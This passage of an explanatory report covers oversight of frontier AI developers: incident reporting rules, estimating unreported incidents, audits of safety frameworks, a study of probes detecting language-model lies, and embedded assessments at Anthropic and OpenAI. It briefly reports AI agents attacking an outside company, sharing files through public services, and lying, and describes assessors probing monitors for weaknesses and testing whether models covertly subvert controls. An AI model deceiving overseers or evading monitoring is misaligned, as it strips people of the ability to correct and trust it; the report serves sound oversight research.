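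The European definition of a *serious incident* is wider. It includes serious harm to property, to the environment or to people's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, which developers sign voluntarily, the first report is due within 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

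The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Code's commitments extend to a model's development, so it is unclear how the European rules apply when an unreleased model attacks an outside company during a test. In the Hugging Face attack, only about 5% of the agents ran on a model that was already public. A duty to report might have depended on those agents.

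California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the European ones start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the deadlines don't apply to incidents that a developer never detects. California also exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish yearly summaries, but only of anonymised, combined information, so readers won't be able to compare developers.

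### What aviation learns without a rate

Aviation regulators have long used incident reports even though they can't calculate an incident rate from them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

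The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, passes on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports voluntarily, and NASA removes their names. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert the regulator, an airport or a manufacturer.

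NASA tells users that they can't infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, because nobody knows what share of events people report. A count of reports on one kind of event is only a lower bound on how many occurred. This matters little for the reporting system's main purpose, because one clear account of a misleading approach chart is enough reason to correct the chart, however many crews it has confused.

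AI incident reports can work in the same way. Two of OpenAI's six reports describe agents that communicated through a software repository or shared files through a public hosting site. Other developers can check whether their own agents can access similar services, even without knowing how often OpenAI's agents used them.

NASA's system collects reports from individuals rather than companies, and NASA has no power to punish them. OpenAI's framework lacks both features, since the company decides what to publish. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. A confidential channel for staff at all developers would let them report incidents that their companies choose not to publish. Waiving penalties would deprive an attorney general of some evidence, but the regulator could exclude serious attacks from the waiver, as aviation does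 with accidents.

### Estimating the incidents on no list

Overseers with two independent lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents are missing from both. The method is called *capture–recapture*, after the way biologists count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 40 incidents, a second has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 30 entries are 30% of the total, so there were about 100:

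$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists share only 12 incidents, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

The estimate depends heavily on matching the entries correctly. If an analyst recognises only 10 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 120. The two anonymous incidents in METR's list would be hard to match.

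The calculation also assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. This is usually false for incident lists, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both. Suppose there are 200 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 150 quiet, and each list independently includes 60% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Each list then has 45 entries, and they share about 19.5 on average. The estimate is 45 × 45 / 19.5, or about 104, roughly half the true number. Because conspicuous incidents make up about 18 of the 19.5 shared entries, the overlap makes each list appear to include about 43% of all incidents, when it includes 22.5%.

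The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would therefore make a poor pair, since both rely heavily on the news. A developer's log search and reports from outside victims would be better, because they detect incidents in different ways. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but no number of lists will reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

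Copying between lists causes a similar error. Suppose OpenAI's search had found exactly 80 losses of control, and outsiders had independently found 10, of which 8 were among OpenAI's 80. The estimate would be 80 × 10 / 8, or 100. If OpenAI then added the other two after hearing about them, its list would have 82 entries and include all 10 of the outsiders' cases. The estimate would fall to 82, the same as the number on OpenAI's list, as if no incidents were missing. To avoid this, California would need a list of the incidents showing who found each one first, rather than a total.

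## Audits of whether developers follow their stated practices

Incident lists record failures that somebody noticed. An overseer may also want to know whether a developer takes the precautions it claims to take, including when nothing goes wrong. To find out, the overseer can use an *audit*, in which an independent examiner compares what an organisation does with a written standard and gives a conclusion that other people can rely on.

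Accountants have long checked whether companies follow their stated financial practices, but such audits are new for AI safety. Frontier developers publish *safety frameworks*, documents that set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report that developers hold ordinary security certificates and hire outsiders to test particular model capabilities. The researchers saw little evidence that anyone checks whether developers follow their frameworks.

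### Auditing one promise

Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework promises a safety review before every release. An audit of that promise has six parts.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Criterion, the standard to measure against | Someone outside the launching team reviews every release before it reaches users |
| Claim by the developer | All 612 releases last year had such a review |
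| Control, the procedure that should make the claim true | The launch software blocks a release until a reviewer signs |
| Test of the control's design | The auditor follows one release from proposal to launch, then tries to launch a dummy release without a signature |
| Test of its operation | The auditor draws releases at random and looks for a valid review of each |
| Opinion | The developer kept its promise, kept it with stated exceptions, or did not keep it |

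The audit's result depends heavily on how the criterion defines a release. The 612 releases consist of 12 new models and 600 smaller changes. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a looser filter can make a system riskier even if the model stays the same, so an auditor who counted only new models could miss important changes. The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, because it is tempting to excuse lapses after finding them. For example, a reviewer might have signed a day after the launch, or reviewed an earlier version than the one users got.

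The design test may show that the control could never have worked. If members of the launching team can sign as reviewers, a full set of signatures is weak evidence of independent review. If executives can override the block in an emergency, the auditor needs to examine every release made under an override, because those are the most likely to have gone out without review.

For the operation test, the auditor must start from the releases and look for a review of each one, because a sample of completed reviews would miss any release that was never reviewed. The auditor should take the list of releases from the software that deploys changes and compare it with a separate record, such as the version history that customers see.

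### Why 59 releases

The auditor can check all 12 new models. For the 600 smaller changes, a common choice is to draw 59 at random. The calculation is the one that gave a 1% bound for 300 clean agent sessions, with the limit set at 5% instead. At that failure rate, the chance of a clean sample would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$$

If 5% of a large set of changes had failed, a random sample of 58 would contain no failures 5.1% of the time. So 59 is the smallest sample that, if it contains no failures, supports the statement "under 5% failed" at 95% confidence. Because there are only 600 changes here, 56 draws would be enough.

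Even if all 59 sampled changes were reviewed, as many as 28 others may not have been. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the changes were, so it makes sense for the auditor to check every change that gave a model new powers, along with all 12 new models.

If the auditor finds one failure among the 59, the upper bound rises to 7.8% and the sample no longer supports the statement. To allow for one failure, the auditor should have planned to draw 93 from the start. Drawing another 34 only after seeing the failure gives the developer a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing the developer from about 5% to 7.5%.

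These checks cover only whether reviews took place. A reviewer who signs after two minutes satisfies the control just as fully as one who spends a week. To assess the quality of the reviews, the auditor has to repeat some of them and compare the results.

### Levels of assurance

Auditors traditionally describe their confidence in words. To give *reasonable assurance*, they do enough testing to state positively that the company complied in all important respects. For *limited assurance*, they do less, mostly reading documents and asking questions, and state only that they saw nothing to suggest the company didn't comply. A hurried reader can mistake the weaker statement for the stronger one. Neither term stands for a fixed percentage, and a clean sample of 59 is only part of the evidence for an auditor's opinion.

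Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits of frontier developers. Each level adds to the evidence of the one below it. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; selected documents; talks with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
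| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments; repeats of some of the developer's own tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; accounts of computing use; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
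| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor of safety reviews would mostly read the policy and ask staff about it. At level 2, the auditor would look up the records of sampled releases, at level 3 watch release decisions as staff make them, and at level 4 search for releases that the developer had hidden. Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 2 conclusion, that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", covers only one release. To draw conclusions about the year's releases, the auditor also needs a random sample.

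The levels are also meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which readers wrongly apply an auditor's correct finding about one part of a company to the whole. For example, a developer may control its flagship product well while its researchers use an internal version with far wider permissions. Or it may protect the public interface but guard the model's parameters poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

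Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 2 was achievable by the middle of the year and the two highest levels possibly in 2027, if large investments began soon. They accept that some other fields would not call a level 1 engagement an audit, so an overseer who reads that a developer has "passed an audit" should ask at which level.

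### Reviewing an argument

Some safety claims are about risk rather than procedures. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Signatures and log entries could not confirm that claim, so METR reviewed the argument for it, using the report and some non-public material.

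METR had significant problems with Anthropic's argument, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unsuitable. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Separately, the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it, and that speedup might also contribute to a catastrophe.

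METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports is some evidence because outsiders could use Opus 4.6, unlike an internal model.

An auditor testing controls would have checked whether Anthropic sent the survey to the right people, recorded their answers correctly and had the right person approve the report. The auditor might have caught the miscounted answer. But Anthropic could have followed every step of its procedure and still drawn too strong a conclusion from a weak survey. METR, which reviewed the argument, could have found it flawless without learning whether staff followed the release procedure.

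METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. It recommends the first, which is sensible because readers of a review that covers only the corrected report cannot tell how good the developer's work was before outsiders checked it.

### What auditors gain from access, data and computing power

Auditors generally want more access to a model than developers want to give them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits to measure how much the extra access helps. They replaced the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that receives information from a model and must answer one question about it.

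The experiment varied three resources, with 64 runs of each combination. *Access* ranged from the model's answers alone, to the numerical scores behind them, to its *hidden layers*, the intermediate steps of its calculation. *Data* was the number of queries or transcripts, and *compute* was the size of the probe.

| Question for the probe | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
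| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and compute |
| Did the developer swap the model's answer for another? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Is this reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

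For the first question, the probe estimated the *fairness gap*, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is an average over the model's answers, which an auditor can measure with enough queries.

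To answer the second question, the researchers simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor submitted a query, the developer returned the model's answer to a different query, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. The researchers measured how often the probe ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes given only the model's decision stayed at about 50%, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the score behind the decision improved the result by 8 percentage points on average, adding the last hidden layer by another 6, and adding the first hidden layer by another 5. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

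In the lie-detection task, more data could make up for some missing access. Probes scored 90% on the same measure with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 92% with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 98% with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Each further layer added a point or less on average, although probes of one model, Mistral, kept improving.

Those probes were trained on lies that models told because they were instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 99% to 67%, even with full access and the most data. In one test, where models changed their answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the instructed lies.

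The exact numbers are unlikely to hold at frontier developers. The small classifiers took only five inputs, and the language models were openly available and tested on benchmark data. The researchers knew which replies were lies, so they could train the probes on labelled examples. An auditor inside a developer would have few confirmed lies to train on, and a dangerous model might lie in a way that nobody has labelled. Some of the published charts also show the best of the 64 runs, which makes the probes look better than they typically were.

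The reason for the pattern probably carries over. An auditor estimating averages of a model's answers mainly needs many answers, but more answers will not settle whether somebody has tampered with them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify the access, data and compute needed for each kind of audit. They did not test documents, logs or interviews, which an auditor of the 612 releases would mostly use.

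### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Goyal and colleagues note that people with only ordinary query access have worked out properties of models, extracted their training data and copied their abilities. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information passing between them.

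One proposal for protecting sensitive material is to control how auditors see it. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, divide the most sensitive subjects among team members, and sign contracts that penalise leaks. Companies negotiating a merger already use similar arrangements. Technology that lets a developer hide its model from the auditor, and the auditor hide its tests from the developer, is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in use.

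Secrecy is a weaker objection to audits of whether a developer followed its stated practices than to audits of what a model can do or whether it deceives people. To check 59 safety reviews, an auditor needs launch records, signatures and dates, not the model's parameters. Access to the model also seems to help most with questions about capabilities and deception.

The fee is small for a large company. A level 2 audit priced at $1 million would take 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year. Delay and staff time may cost more than the fee. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the models themselves as the most expensive and disruptive, because they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of governance, which cover matters such as who may approve a release and who can overrule the approver, cost less and stay valid for longer.

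A developer can also set up an *internal audit* department, whose staff report to the board. Keeping the work in-house reduces the risk of leaks, but employees may find it harder to criticise their employer. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists and decide which material each sees.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor can lack independence too, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a regulator changes this arrangement.

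Certain factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers and the state regulator randomly divided 473 of these factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

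Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The regulator introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal because they could expose false reports. They worked partly because a second team can measure pollution again. A second auditor could just as easily recheck whether 59 releases had reviews, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a review was thorough enough. Random assignment would also be harder in AI because few firms have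 the skills to audit a frontier developer.

Brundage and colleagues favour some similar safeguards. They want somebody other than the developer to pay for audits at level 3 and above. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

### What laws and bills require

Illinois SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying. A bipartisan group in the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan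 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee.

| Rule | Developers covered | What somebody must check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Compliance with the law, and internal controls, every year | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework, every year | Bill |
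| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months | Bill |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Whether risk management is adequate | Voluntary |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditor must assess the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to promise less so that the audit is easier to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but mostly leaves developers to decide how strict to be.

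The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have government-licensed private verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough, including those for internal deployment. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, although the penalty would come only after something had gone wrong. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team could catch a false report soon after an auditor filed it.

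The two texts also differ in who sees the results. Under the earlier Illinois text, auditors may read unredacted material, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send the same version to the state. The FRONTIER Act has similar rules for its compliance audits, but its licensed verifiers would send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. They would also have to describe any limits on their access, so officials could tell whether a finding of no problems came from a full or partial examination.

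Both texts let developers choose their auditors but prohibit financial ties between the two and fees that depend on the audit's result. The Gujarat results suggest these prohibitions may not be enough, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

The European Code leaves even more up to the company. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must assign responsibility for checking its risk management and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. An internal department or an outside firm can do the checks.

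California legislators have proposed ways to organise the audit market. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

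## Assessors working inside a developer

An auditor who checks 59 safety reviews can confirm that somebody signed them, but must know which records to ask for. Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical developer sign before the test results arrive whenever a launch is running late. No document will record this, but an assessor who sits in the launch meetings for a month will probably notice.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an *embedded assessment*. Independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get employee-like access to its internal systems, staff and documents, meaning about as much access as the developer gives its own staff for similar work.

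Insiders can examine systems in use as well as unwritten habits. A developer could give outsiders a copy of its monitoring system to test, but the outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which changes whenever staff give agents new tools or permissions. Insiders can also follow leads that nobody thought to put on a request list. If they see an odd entry in an incident log, they can ask the engineer who wrote it about it that afternoon. METR described one weakness it found while working inside Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

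The assessors' presence can also change what they see. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors can't read.

### Terms that affect the evidence

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least three subjects: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from accessing, and *alignment*, meaning whether models behave as their developer intends. They also encourage developers and assessors to cover other subjects, such as how well the developer protects its models' parameters from theft. A narrow assessment can still be good, as long as nobody mistakes a finding about monitoring for a finding about theft.

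Within that scope, assessors need access to systems, staff and documents, because each can expose errors in the others. They can test whether a safeguard works now, read incident logs to see how it worked before they arrived, and ask engineers to explain any difference. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any refusal. Assessors then know where their coverage is incomplete.

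A fixed assessment period is easy to plan, but it discourages assessors from pursuing unexpected findings that emerge near the end. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed six days on site instead of the planned two, and OpenAI had to agree to the extra visits. An assessment can instead run until the assessors have finished an agreed set of tests, or continue indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because internal systems change quickly.

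If the developer decides when to hold an assessment, it may invite assessors when it expects a good result. Agreeing on events that trigger an assessment, such as a serious incident or a big jump in a model's abilities, reduces that problem. But many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the assessors depend on the developer to report them.

Publication rules can distort the evidence even if every assessment is sound. Some agreements might include an *exit clause*, which lets a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Suppose ten developers host assessments, four get bad results, and three of those four use the clause. Only one of the seven published reports (14%) would then show bad results, although four of the ten assessments (40%) found them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter.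 Under their proposal, developers could redact sensitive details but not findings they dislike, and assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

Developers have legal reasons to resist. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A developer that fears a similar order may prefer to keep bad findings out of writing, which would leave less evidence for later assessors.

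### The first trials

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, Anthropic, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks there trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring and security systems for internal agents, according to METR's *Updates*. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

This design is good at showing that weaknesses exist. One person found several in the monitoring in three weeks, but the trial could not show how many remained or how often agents had used them. Two assessors working separately could have estimated the number remaining from the overlap between their lists, as in the capture–recapture method for incidents.

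The trial had other limits. METR's published account does not mention any test of whether alarms reached a reviewer in time to prevent harm, or describe an agreed procedure for escalating if Anthropic had declined to fix something. The trial was a one-off, with only a tentative plan to return.

A similar exercise ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave the two researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They too found new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

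OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose what it had redacted on their own. The findings describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers worked.

### Anthropic's pledge in practice

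In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside assessors "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

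METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This differs considerably from ordinary model testing. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

Anthropic puts its outside evaluators in three tiers, and only METR, in the top tier, has employee-like access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely.

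Anthropic has delivered the main things it promised, though it is too early to judge the results. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it is unclear whether either relied on the new access. Redactions may matter more than the lack of a veto, given how much evidence Anthropic cut from METR's report on the company's accelerating development.

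Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He is right that they will leave whole areas unexamined, but six people can do a lot on questions they can answer from a random sample. Reading full time at five minutes a log, they could cover about 11,500 of the hypothetical developer's 1,000,000 monthly sessions. If they chose those sessions at random and found no breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate would be about one in 3,800.

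### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms of the four agreements.

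| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; staff whom OpenAI selects | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
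| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo's assessment is the easiest to translate into claims about populations, because it will test four stated claims:

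1. Training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to support because it covers every agent session. It also depends on the claim about detection. If monitors can't recognise the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts in the logs is weak evidence that there were none. METR's assessment covers only the largest run. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, but its conclusions may not hold for smaller runs with different training.

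The agreements give assessors less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

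Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the assessors also work under different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. An overseer will still need an audit to check this.

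METR's list of publications on 23 November, a week after the announcement, contained no report from the new work.

### Resident inspectors and the risk of familiarity

Regulators in some industries have used resident inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Unlike METR at Anthropic, these agencies have a legal right to inspect, so a company can't end the arrangement when it dislikes a report.

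Inspectors who stay get to know the systems, but they may also become friendly with the people they inspect, or hope to work for them. Such inspectors start to see things as the company does, which economists call *capture*. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before. Part of the difference could be real improvement since the earlier visit, but familiarity would also produce it.

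The Wells Fargo scandal shows how resident examiners can miss a problem even after hearing about it. Bank staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers never requested. According to the OCC's own review in 2017, its examiners knew in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the targets. They raised the number with a senior executive, but the OCC found no record that they had investigated the cause. Regulatory capture could explain this, but so could an excessive workload.

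Regulators try to limit capture by rotating inspectors and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. With rotation, however, each new inspector has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and in AI few people are qualified to take over. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere could review the embedded team's findings instead.

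An AI assessor's organisation may also have ties to the developer, if only because it needs continued access, as METR does. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

### Announced and randomly timed visits

Suppose the hypothetical developer switches off an expensive monitor on one day in five to save computing power. If assessors announce their visit, staff can make sure it is running that day. Four visits on randomly chosen days would catch the gap with a probability of

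$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

and twelve visits would raise this to 93%. The days visited are a probability sample of all days, so clean results also support a bound. Twelve clean visits rule out, at 95% confidence, that the monitor is off on more than 22% of days.

Random timing matters most for things that leave no trace, such as how carefully the night shift handles an alarm. An assessor who can read reliable logs may not need random timing to check the monitor, because the logs will show every day it was off, whenever the visit takes place. Charnock and colleagues similarly note that surprise adds little if a developer would find the evidence hard to manipulate anyway. The possibility of a visit can also keep people careful between visits.

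Nuclear, food and drug inspectors all make unannounced visits, but a frontier developer may need days to vet visitors and prepare devices for them, which removes the surprise. Embedded assessors already have badges and laptops, so they can open the queue of alarms at a randomly chosen hour without telling anyone. They can't do this if they need an escort, and the assessors at OpenAI had one in the summer.

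### What staff can tell an assessor

Interviews are good for learning how a process works and where people cut corners. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report used interviews with key employees, alongside internal documents and written answers. If the developer chooses the interviewees, though, assessors may not hear from staff who disagree with management.

A survey can reach more people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work. Many said they worried about losing skills, even though it was their employer asking. Employees may be less open about whether their team has skipped a safety review, because the answer could get them or a colleague into trouble.

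Suppose the hypothetical developer asks 400 staff whether they have seen a review skipped. Of the 240 who reply, 12 say yes. That is 5% of the replies, but the share of all 400 could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, depending on what the 160 who didn't reply have seen. People who have seen a skipped review have more reason to stay silent, so the true share is probably above 5%. The number of skipped reviews is also unknown, since all 12 may have seen the same one.

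Assessors can make honest answers safer with a method called *randomised response*. Each employee tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer yes whatever the truth, and on tails they answer truthfully. If all 400 take part and 220 say yes, about 200 of those answers come from the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly 200 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated share of employees whose true answer is yes is 10%. Nobody can tell which employees admitted anything. The estimate is less precise than one from direct questioning, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 20%, compared with 7% to 13% if all 400 answered a direct question honestly.

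A whistleblower can establish that a particular review was skipped, which a survey can't. If a credible witness saw it happen and can name the release and the date, the assessor can check the record. A matching record proves that the review was skipped, however many colleagues saw nothing. But a single case is little evidence of how often reviews are skipped.

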